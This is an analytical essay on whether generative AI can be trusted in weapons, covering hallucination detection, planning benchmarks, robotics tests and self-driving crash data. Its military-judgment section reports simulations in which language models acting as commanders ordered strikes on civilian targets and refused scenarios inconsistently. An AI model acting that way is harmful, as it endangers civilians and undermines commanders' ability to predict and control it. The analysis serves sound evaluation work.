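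Inception-v3 is now outdated. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test of newer systems and people. It used 147 pictures of 51 kinds of object, upright or rotated, and offered two labels for each, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9 percent and the best network built only for vision scored 70.1 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that handles both text and images, scored 97.7 percent. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled another network, which made the test harder for networks. But it was still much easier than the 2018 test, which offered 1,000 labels instead of two.

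Gemini's score complicates Cummings' case for keeping generative AI out of weapons, because Gemini is generative and came closest to human performance, while the specialized vision networks did far worse. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 also had trouble with the rotated objects, though, so being generative doesn't guarantee a high score. People did much worse when they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, which brought them close to the networks' level. It is therefore easier for a weapon to outperform a hurried pilot than an analyst with time to look. But a high score can't be used to predict which pictures Gemini will get wrong.

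### Two kinds of uncertainty

Cummings distinguishes two reasons why a network may be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation in the data. For example, a distant truck and a distant tank may both appear as a smudge of twenty pixels, and no amount of training will recover the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a sharp picture may show a kind of truck that was not in the training data. Developers who know that such trucks exist can reduce this uncertainty by collecting pictures of them.

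The operator would want to respond differently in the two cases. Flying the drone closer can help if the picture is blurry, but if the truck is unfamiliar, a sharper picture may only make the network more confident in its mistake. The network's percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases, since either could produce "tank, 60 percent". Researchers have tried to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but Cummings notes that they can be hard to separate in neural networks.

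Cummings considers epistemic uncertainty especially important for safety because of what she calls out-of-distribution occurrences, which are inputs unlike those in training. This problem, known as distribution shift, is worse in war than in most settings because the enemy is trying to look like something else.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a language model's randomness to catch some of its errors. They looked for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

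Their program first puts the same question to the model several times with random sampling switched on. They used ten answers. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simpler version, where *p* is the share of the answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups, the formula is:

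semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

(The standard version also takes into account how probable the model found each answer. The two performed about equally well.)

Suppose the CIA had asked a language model ten times in 1999 for the address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If six answers gave the new address, three the old one and one a street across town, the entropy of the answers would be 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90.

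| The model's ten answers | Semantic entropy | What the score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All give the new address | 0 | Trust the answer, which is right |
| Six new, three old, one elsewhere | 0.90 | Check the answer |
| Ten different addresses | 2.30 | Do not use the answer |
| All give the old address | 0 | Trust the answer, which is wrong |

The method misses the case in the last row. A model trained mostly on documents from before the embassy moved could give the old address every time, and its entropy would be as low as that of a model that always gave the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model has learned a mistake from its training data or makes systematic reasoning errors.

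The researchers tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, general knowledge, real Google queries and school arithmetic, using several open models of the time. They scored it by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing at random would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Cummings, who mentions the technique in passing, could have given it more credit for predicting errors, though it still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

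The method also raises false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. In a targeting system, it might do the same with "a truck" and "a fuel truck". Cummings also asks for a prediction of how large an error will be, which the method cannot provide. It treats all differences in meaning alike, so confusing two neighbouring warehouses raises the entropy as much as confusing a warehouse with an embassy.

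Semantic entropy uses the variation among a model's answers to estimate its uncertainty. A model that always gave the same answer would rank as safer on Cummings' chart, but this method couldn't detect when it was unsure. The sampling that she counts against generative AI is also one of the better ways to find out when it is unsure.

### Consistent errors and the network's internals

The more errors are consistent, the more this blind spot matters. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models science and trivia questions, took each model's most probable answer, and drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 meant the same thing as the first. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing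 and sometimes worse. Newer detectors such as *SelfCheck-Eval* also compare an answer with resampled ones, so they should have the same weakness to the extent that they rely on this comparison.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this also holds for today's much stronger models, which Tan and colleagues did not test, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that repeating the question does not reveal.

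Tan and colleagues had more success looking inside the network. While a model produces an answer, each layer computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden states. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to detect wrong answers from these numbers. On self-consistent errors, probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86. The scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the researchers also fed the answer to a different language model and used a probe on its hidden states. The second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. A larger Llama model made the same consistent error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong.

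A military could have an unrelated model check every answer, but it should first make sure that the two models fail on different inputs. In an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, more than 99 percent of the pictures that fooled the image classifier Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same photographs, though all three were so bad at unusual poses that a large overlap was to be expected.

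Probes come closer than semantic entropy to inspecting a network's logic, but they don't give a tester a rule to read. A probe can flag an answer that looks like earlier wrong answers, but it doesn't identify what went wrong, so an engineer can't repair the fault as they could a bad line in a missile-defence program. The probe is also a neural network, so it too tends to be less reliable outside its training data. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on science questions and used it on trivia, or the reverse, its scores on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. A probe trained on exercises might lose accuracy in the same way in its first real war.

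### How often language models hallucinate

In the 2025 paper, Cummings supports her case with very high hallucination rates from quite different tests. The 28.6 percent for GPT-4 in scientific writing comes from a study of the references it supplied for systematic reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. The 58 percent for ChatGPT 4 comes from a study of questions about American court cases. The range of 33 to 79 percent comes from OpenAI's own April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini, and covers short factual questions answered from memory. All these models are now old. She also cites a study in which models given source material still had hallucination rates of 27.6 percent when summarizing news and 68.6 percent when turning data into text.

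The best recent figures are much lower, at least for factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering. The test measures how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28 percent, and that the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a new Google model had a rate of 4.2 percent, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

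The 4.2 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If it answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would get about 21 of the other 500 wrong and decline to answer 479. The comparison with 2025 is rough because Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed, revised and added questions in the meantime. A model can also have a low rate even if it can answer few questions correctly, as long as it declines nearly all the others. Artificial Analysis has listed a rate of 1 percent for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

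Harder tasks still produced high hallucination rates in early 2026. *HalluHard* (2026) is a test of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, in which an early mistake can carry over into later answers. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the test appeared that February, hallucinated in more than 30 percent of cases with web search and in 60 percent without it. Stronger models have come out since. For reading images, the closest recent test is Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which has 161 tasks based on scientific pictures and runs each one three times. In November 2026, the best model was right all three times on 103 tasks (64 percent).

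None of these tests involves choosing or identifying a military target, and their rates range from 4 to 60 percent, so no single figure is likely to apply to that task. A defence ministry that wanted to know the rate for its system would have to measure it on the system's own task.

*HalluWorld* (2026) comes closest to the kind of prediction Cummings wants. Its designers describe a small artificial grid world to a model and ask questions about it, so they know every true answer and can change one condition at a time. On the twelve hardest settings, the best models hallucinated 15 to 20 percent of the time on average, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from zero in one setting to 46 percent in another. Like Cummings' example of a car that sees nonexistent objects in tunnels, these results identify conditions that make errors more likely. But a war has far more conditions than the handful in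 a grid world, including many that nobody has listed.

Total errors can also rise as models improve, if people use them more. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Cummings cites a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala to support the view that hallucinations are inevitable. Roughly, the argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. If many people's birthdays appear only once in that data, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that imitates the data faithfully will sometimes state a birthday for someone whose birthday is missing. The model can only produce a date that looks like a typical birthday, so the date will usually be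 wrong.

The theorem applies to a model that imitates its training text and has to give an answer. A complete system can also say "I don't know". A program that gives this reply to every question never hallucinates, so not every possible system has to hallucinate. But it is hard to build a system that declines when it should and is still useful.

Developers have often rewarded models for answering when they should decline. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulation to training that favours fluent answers over well-judged refusals. Tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise also encourage a model to always guess. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than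 wrong. Part of the fall from 28 to 4.2 percent may be due to the new questions, but such a low rate from a model that also answers many questions correctly is good evidence that developers can teach a model to decline.

For a weapon, declining would mean not firing, or passing the decision to a person. This suits a drone looking for vehicles to attack, where Cummings has called not firing the safe state. It suits missile defence less well, because a system that declines to shoot at an incoming rocket lets it through. In either case the designers would have to choose how high the system's confidence must be before it acts, and they could make it as cautious as they liked about blurred pictures and strange vehicles. But this caution depends on the system detecting some uncertainty, so it would not stop a model that had learned only the embassy's old address from answering.

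## Whether AI can reason under battlefield uncertainty

A weapon that holds fire because of uncertainty must still take some other action, such as circling, moving closer or returning. Cummings doubts that any AI can make such choices well in war. In the 2025 paper, she sorts reasoning into four levels, based on skill, rules, knowledge and expertise. Each level builds on the one below and handles more uncertainty, which grows as the world differs more from the system's estimate of it. She argues that today's drones are reliable only at the first two levels.

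| Level | What the agent does | Drone example | What it can cope with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Makes automatic corrections | Holding level flight | Disturbances that its sensors measure |
| Rule | Follows stored procedures | Staying inside an area and taking pictures | Situations that somebody listed beforehand |
| Knowledge | Makes a plan when no rule fits | Evading a hostile jet | Situations nobody listed |
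| Expertise | Imagines how each choice might turn out and judges between them | Deciding whether to bomb a factory whose purpose is in dispute | Missing or false information about the target itself |

An autopilot can hold a drone level in a gust unlike any before it, because it only has to measure the tilt and move the control surfaces until the tilt is gone. It can do nothing about problems that its sensors don't measure. Rules let the drone handle events that somebody foresaw, such as clouds hiding the ground it is meant to photograph. In an unforeseen event, the agent has to predict the effects of its own actions and make up a plan. Expertise is needed when even a good plan depends on facts that nobody has, and someone must decide anyway.

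### The drone and the milk factory

The US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a Russian jet flew very close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone could fly level and carry out its mission, but it had no rules for protecting itself, and delays kept its remote operators from intervening. Cummings says an ideal drone would have used knowledge-based reasoning to change course, altitude or speed without needing a rule.

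The drone also lacked a rule for this incident. An engineer could now write one telling it to descend and turn away if another aircraft comes within 200 meters, and the next drone would handle the same event at the rule level. The level of reasoning an event demands therefore depends partly on what the designers anticipated. But rules can't cover the first occurrence of something new, and an enemy has every reason to look for things the designers missed. Better reasoning might not have saved this drone, though, since a propeller aircraft can't outrun a fighter.

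Cummings illustrates expertise with the case of a plant in Iraq. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqis put an English sign in front of it labeling it a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and said the sign was a ruse and the building was a biological weapons facility. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. Cummings lists what the decision-maker needed to know, including whether the plant had ever made milk, weapons or both, whether Iraq could have converted it, and whether the English sign was a deception.

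A factory can't move, so by the reasoning of Cummings' 2019 article, this should have been a low-uncertainty attack, like the one in Belgrade. In 2025 she places it at the top of the scale. The uncertainty is about what the target is, and knowing its location doesn't reduce that. Her exception for fixed targets therefore looks less safe, since a building is an easy target only after someone has established what it is for.

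The factory is weaker evidence for human judgment than Cummings suggests. Experienced people made the decision, and 35 years later there is still no agreement that they were right. They lacked information that a machine with better reasoning would also have lacked. At most, it could have recognized that the evidence was inconclusive.

### The GPT-4 results behind her argument

Cummings relies mostly on experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to show that generative AI has not reached the upper two levels. She did not count preprints as published research, and GPT-4 was the newest model that many published papers had tested. Excluding preprints is a defensible standard for quality, but it meant she judged the field by a model more than two years old.

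Cummings' figure of about 12 percent for planning comes from puzzles. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could list the moves needed to rearrange three to five colored blocks into a given stack, or solve small logistics problems. A plan counted only if every step was possible and the last one reached the goal. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34 percent of the block puzzles and 14 percent of the logistics problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only 2 to 4 percent of the block puzzles, although the disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program. They ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, so random word choice does not explain the failures.

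Cummings writes that GPT-4 succeeded only 12 percent of the time "without significant human intervention", but Valmeekam and colleagues used software, not people, to help it. One program repaired GPT-4's plans, and another found errors and reported them to GPT-4 so it could try again. GPT-4 did better with either program than alone.

*Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested route planning with 496 small grid maps made of text symbols. Each prompt asked for directions from a house to an office around obstacles. GPT-4 reached the office on 10.3 percent of the maps when told not to visualize anything, and on 14.7 percent when told to draw the state of the map after each step. Cummings attributes the improvement to "visualizing grid tiling", but tiling was a separate puzzle about fitting shapes into a rectangle, on which GPT-4 scored 64 percent with the same drawing prompt.

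The range Cummings gives, 7.9 to 53.3 percent, measures how accurately AI draws spatial arrangements. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) tested whether image generators could draw two objects in a stated arrangement, such as one to the right of the other. Stable Diffusion got 7.9 percent right, often because it left an object out, and minDALL-E, a public imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, got up to 53.3 percent. Another imitation got only 2.4 percent, so the true range was wider than the one Cummings gives. We can learn little about weapons from these scores, because weapons have to interpret a scene rather than draw one.

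From these results Cummings concluded that "spatial planning is well outside the ability of GenAI". That was a fair description of GPT-4.

### What newer models can do

Language models can now solve the kind of planning puzzles that GPT-4 failed to solve. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without assistance, solved about 97 percent of the tasks from PlanBench, a collection of similar puzzles, some with disguised names.

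In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test of 360 new tasks, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so it was not relying only on familiar words. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, Rovers, where a conventional planner solved 34.

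Cummings also wrote that generative AI struggles with mathematics, but that claim was already out of date when the conference took place in December 2025. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems.

Planning puzzles and proofs come with their rules written out, so a skeptic could say they don't test knowledge-based reasoning as Cummings defines it. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing it, because its turn-based games have no instructions and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and up to 99.9 percent when the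 surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With that reasoning preserved, and at its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The leading models had scored under 1 percent when the games came out in March 2026.

These results are evidence against the view that AI can act only on rules that somebody gave it. But ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. They also differ from war in that no opponent changes the rules once the player has learned them, and losing a level doesn't kill anyone.

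AI has improved more slowly at controlling physical machines. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a report from Anthropic, describes tests of language models connected to several robots, most of them simulated. No model could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up. When the models moved a robot arm directly, the best one completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models did much better when they only gave directions to a separate network, already trained to walk or grasp, that controlled the joints. On eleven tests of navigation and spatial reasoning with a four-legged robot, the best model scored 54 out of 100, and models still failed at tasks that required a stable memory of where things were.

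In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 episodes. This is a large advance on GPT-4, which got lost on a text map, but a robot that fails so often at household and industrial tasks is not a strong candidate for battlefield use.

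The results also don't fit the order of Cummings' four levels. She describes an agent that masters skills first, then rules, then knowledge, but language models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and still cannot keep a humanoid upright. This may not matter much for a drone, because the autopilot already supplies the skill and a language model could direct the autopilot. Berman and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with a robot arm. The combination usually did worse than the arm's own controller alone, because the language model sometimes overrode good movements, although the strongest models did help with tasks that the controller couldn't do by itself.

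Speed is a further obstacle. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second, and the language models that Berman and colleagues used could make fewer than one. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models worked, which would be impossible in a real encounter with a Russian jet. A drone that had to query a large model in a distant data center could have run into the same kind of delay that defeated the MQ-9's human operators.

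### Tests of military judgment

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as commanders and chose military actions over several turns. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, which a test of a single decision would have missed. The average score for expected casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

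*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real battles since 1945, with the names removed. The researchers added legal dilemmas, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building, and counted how often each model recommended a lawful action.

| Model | Lawful recommendations | Decision quality in open or desert terrain | Decision quality in cities |
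| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model | 31.0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Decision quality is a score from 0 to 1 for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. All nine models did worse in cities than in open country, and worse when one side greatly outnumbered the other. Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted between 20 and 80 percent of the information in each scenario, which makes this the closest of these tests to real battlefield uncertainty. They call the loss of performance when information was missing catastrophic. Models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding broke the law less often.

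The 92 percent figure warrants some caution. Three of the nine contestants, including Claude, were also the judges, though they worked from checklists by experts in military law. All the contestants were language models, so the scores can't show whether an officer would have done better, a comparison that Cummings' 2019 standard requires. The scenarios were also written descriptions that used words like "hospital", so they didn't test whether a model could identify what it was seeing, as in the problem of the truck and the tank.

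The small models matter because a drone without a reliable link would have to run its model on board. On a gaming laptop, the three small models in the test took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them saved roughly ten seconds, but Llama's share of lawful recommendations fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. In early 2026, the models that could fit on a drone were too slow to save it from a jet and made lawful recommendations too rarely to be trusted with its weapons, though better small models may have appeared since.

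### Whether unpredictability is enough

In the 2025 paper, Cummings claims that AI reasons too badly to control weapons and that nobody can predict when its reasoning will fail. She sometimes makes both claims in the same sentence, as when she writes that language models "cannot reliably and predictably demonstrate consistent reasoning".

The first claim has lost much of its support. The planning and mathematics results have made her evidence outdated, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn to act in a situation for which it has no rules. She could still defend the claim for small onboard models, for machines that must react in a fraction of a second, and for decisions made with much of the information missing, but these are gaps in performance that better models might close.

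Higher scores do not rebut the second claim, because a score is an average over a whole test and a commander has to rely on a single decision. Averages can also hide sudden failures. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than its predecessor at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. But on a task where the robot has to find its way around invisible walls, it scored 3 percent, down from its predecessor's 15 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, with only its own notes to rely on, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off and 17.5 percent on the low reasoning setting, though one would expect some reasoning to be better than none. Its results in the other arrangement were nearly perfect, yet it had a hallucination rate of 51 percent in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge.

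In WARBENCH, the models' refusals were inconsistent. The three commercial models declined every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model declined any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. An army that had tested such a system only on the former Soviet scenarios would not have discovered the refusals until it used the system in a war.

Some failures are becoming more predictable. All nine models do worse in cities and in lopsided fights, which is a limited example of the kind of prediction Cummings asks for. A military could use this finding to restrict a model to open terrain.

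Unpredictable errors also matter less when the answer can be checked. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a language model, unlike a conventional planner, may produce a plan that doesn't work. They used a program to test each step of every plan and discarded the plans that failed, so nobody needed to know beforehand which ones would fail. Mathematicians can check proofs the same way. Ordinary software can also check parts of an attack, such as whether a target is on a no-strike list or outside the permitted area. But such a program only compares the plan with a description of the world. The Belgrade strike would have passed this check because the database had the embassy at its old address, and no program could have checked whether the Iraqi plant made milk.

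Suppose that a future model reasoned as well as the best officers, but nobody could predict when it would fail. Only the second claim would then support the prohibition, and it would be a weak basis because people also make unpredictable errors. A rule that disqualified decision-makers for such errors would bar every pilot from carrying weapons. Nobody predicted, for example, that the F-15 pilots would mistake two Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

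Cummings therefore needs a reason to treat software differently, and there are at least two good ones. The first is that copies of a model share their faults. One pilot's mistake is usually limited to one aircraft, but if a network mistakes a certain kind of truck for a tank, every drone running it may do so on the same day. The second is that militaries have long experience of how often pilots make mistakes, but there are no public data on generative AI in weapons. An error rate measured on a test range may also not hold once an enemy starts looking for the model's weaknesses.

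Neither reason supports a prohibition that lasts until researchers can predict hallucinations. A military could reduce the danger of shared faults by using several unrelated models or limiting how many drones run the same one. Testing models under the most hostile conditions testers can create would give a better measure of their error rates. Such testing would be closer to the certification she proposed in 2019 than to the moratorium of 2025. Until someone has done it, unpredictability is a strong argument against letting generative AI identify targets or release weapons when nobody can check its answer before the weapon hits. It is a much weaker argument against the "assistive" uses that she also wants to forbid. For example, if a model translates an intercepted call days before a strike, a human translator can check the translation against the recording.

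## What self-driving cars show about failures found after deployment

Armed forces rarely publish their software's failures, so Cummings uses evidence from self-driving cars instead. Since 2021, NHTSA, the road safety regulator she once advised, has required companies that run automated cars on US public roads to report their crashes. Until June 2025, they had to report contact as minor as a scraped undercarriage. The cars also work somewhat like the weapons she worries about. Neural networks interpret the sensor data, the software plans a path, and the car acts on the plan immediately, among people who never agreed to take part in a trial.

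Cummings' main conclusion is that most of the crashes came from failures that designers had not anticipated and that appeared only once the cars were on the road. If she is right, a military that tested a weapon only in simulation could send it to war with its worst faults undiscovered. The crash reports support a weaker version of her conclusion. They also show that Waymo, the company with by far the most published driverless miles, has a much lower crash rate than human drivers. This counts against her argument that software with unpredictable errors is too dangerous to use.

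### Four kinds of crash

Cummings and Bauchwitz published their analysis in 2024 as *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*. They studied more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California between December 2021 and November 2023, according to the truckers' magazine Land Line (*Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests*, 2025). Much of their data came from reports that companies filed under the federal order. They looked for the cause of each crash, and Cummings gives the breakdown of causes in her 2026 Geneva paper.

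| Category | Share of crashes | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there | The driver behind runs into it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Somebody does something the software did not predict | A car backs out of a driveway, and the self-driving car neither slows nor honks |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car fails to recognize something in its path | A car hits a pole or a gate |
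| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car sees the scene correctly but chooses a bad path | A cyclist crashes into a car that left too little room |

Engineers call the first kind of failure phantom braking. Cummings gives two figures for the share of crashes it causes, about 50 percent and about 20 percent. The lower figure comes from the 2025 paper, where she cited the same study and wrote that missed detections cause about 10 percent of crashes and false detections twice as many, though she added that nobody knew the exact number. Land Line supports the higher figure, but mainly as the share of crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. That share was nearly half, about twice the share among human drivers, and Cummings attributes it to false detections. The "twice" in the 2025 paper may be a garbled version of the comparison with human drivers, or Cummings may have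 been counting only the crashes with clearer signs of a false detection.

### Whether a rear-end crash shows a false detection

Self-driving cars sometimes brake suddenly for no evident reason, which is known as phantom braking. When Land Line's article appeared, NHTSA was investigating Zoox over rear-end collisions caused by such braking. Cummings thinks shadows and low sun may trigger it, though she says nobody knows the cause. On the podcast The Deep View, she said "we think" hallucinations cause a large part, but not all, of the cars' emergency braking. She also said that companies withhold the data that would settle the question.

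Many rear-end crashes have a more ordinary explanation. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6667*, a copy of a federal filing from October 2023, a Waymo was moving slowly through a crowd in San Francisco when it stopped for a crossing pedestrian and the car behind hit it. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6522*, from September 2023, the Waymo was stopping for a red light. Even hard braking can be correct, as in the case *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes, where a car brakes sharply because a pedestrian moves unexpectedly. But some reports would fit Cummings' explanation. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6879*, from December 2023, Waymo wrote only that its car "braked" near an intersection before a vehicle ran into it and caused a minor injury.

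The companies write these narratives themselves and leave a lot out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the narratives and compared the results with the boxes that companies had ticked on the same forms. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative did not mention the airbag. A company that leaves out an airbag may well leave out why the car braked, so a researcher can't tell from the narratives whether the car braked for a phantom obstacle or a real one.

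A high share of rear-end crashes may also be a sign of good driving, because when a driver stops running into other people, a larger share of the remaining crashes will be ones in which other people run into that driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurers' research body IIHS, found 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. In 13 of these, or 20 percent, one other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The share for human drivers in the same areas was 11 percent, so Waymo's was nearly twice as high, much as in Cummings' data. Per million miles, however, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 0.26 times and of human-driven cars 0.43 times, which is 40 percent less often for Waymo. With only 13 crashes, the true difference could be anywhere from 65 percent lower to 3 percent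 higher.

Cummings told The Deep View that self-driving cars are rear-ended twice as often as human drivers. Waymo's cars probably aren't rear-ended twice as often per mile, though rear-endings make up roughly twice as large a share of their crashes as of human drivers' crashes. According to *Safety Impact*, Waymo's web page of crash data, its driverless cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries through June 2026, nearly half of all their injury crashes. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 169.

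The 48 percent reduction is still the smallest that Waymo reports for any type of injury crash. Phantom braking could be offsetting some of the benefit of careful driving, or a car may simply be able to do little about the driver behind it. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking, on the grounds that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52 percent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes suddenly is likely to be hit before it has stopped, which would also make driverless cars less often stationary at impact. The 50 percent is best treated as an upper limit on the rear-end crashes that false detections caused, and only the companies' sensor records could show how far below it the real figure is.

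### The Cruise accident, the bus and the school buses

Cummings' best example of an unexpected action by others is an accident in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. By her account, a driverless Cruise car predicted a collision at least seven seconds before a pedestrian was hit, but it sped up as it approached the predicted point and did not sound its horn. A human-driven car then struck the woman as she crossed the street and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she fell underneath. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but it had no sensors that could detect a person under the car, and its software lost track of her. It then drove to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permission to run driverless cars,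 according to *cruise report*, a summary of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation.

Once the cameras no longer showed the woman, the car's software stopped treating her as present, although another sensor had just recorded an impact. A human driver would probably have got out to look. Cummings says the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory, but that can't be the whole explanation, since software that predicts a collision seven seconds ahead has to track moving objects over time.

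Driving to the curb after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road, and staying put can also be wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Arizona that ran over a teenager's foot and then stayed in place for more than eight minutes. The right action depended on where the injured person was, and neither car had determined that.

In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two rigid halves joined by a flexible section. Engineers had thought such a crash nearly impossible at low speed because the car had lidar. Cruise admitted that the sensors had detected the bus. The software had not identified it correctly and in effect filtered out the rear half, a fault that better sensors would not have fixed.

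The planning mistake Cummings describes in most detail came later. In December 2025, Waymo had to recall the software of all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was injured. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of that month. A fleet can evidently drive that far with a good overall record and still break a rule that every learner driver has to know. Because all the cars ran the same software, they all had the same fault, and the company could correct them together.

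### What designers could have known

Cummings says that designers anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, while hallucinations and trouble with other people's behaviour emerged only in real-world use. This distinction is too neat, because she writes in the same paper that researchers have long known that a car's sensors and software can detect obstacles that don't exist. In 2025, she says more carefully that nobody knew how *prevalent* phantom braking was until researchers collected data on it.

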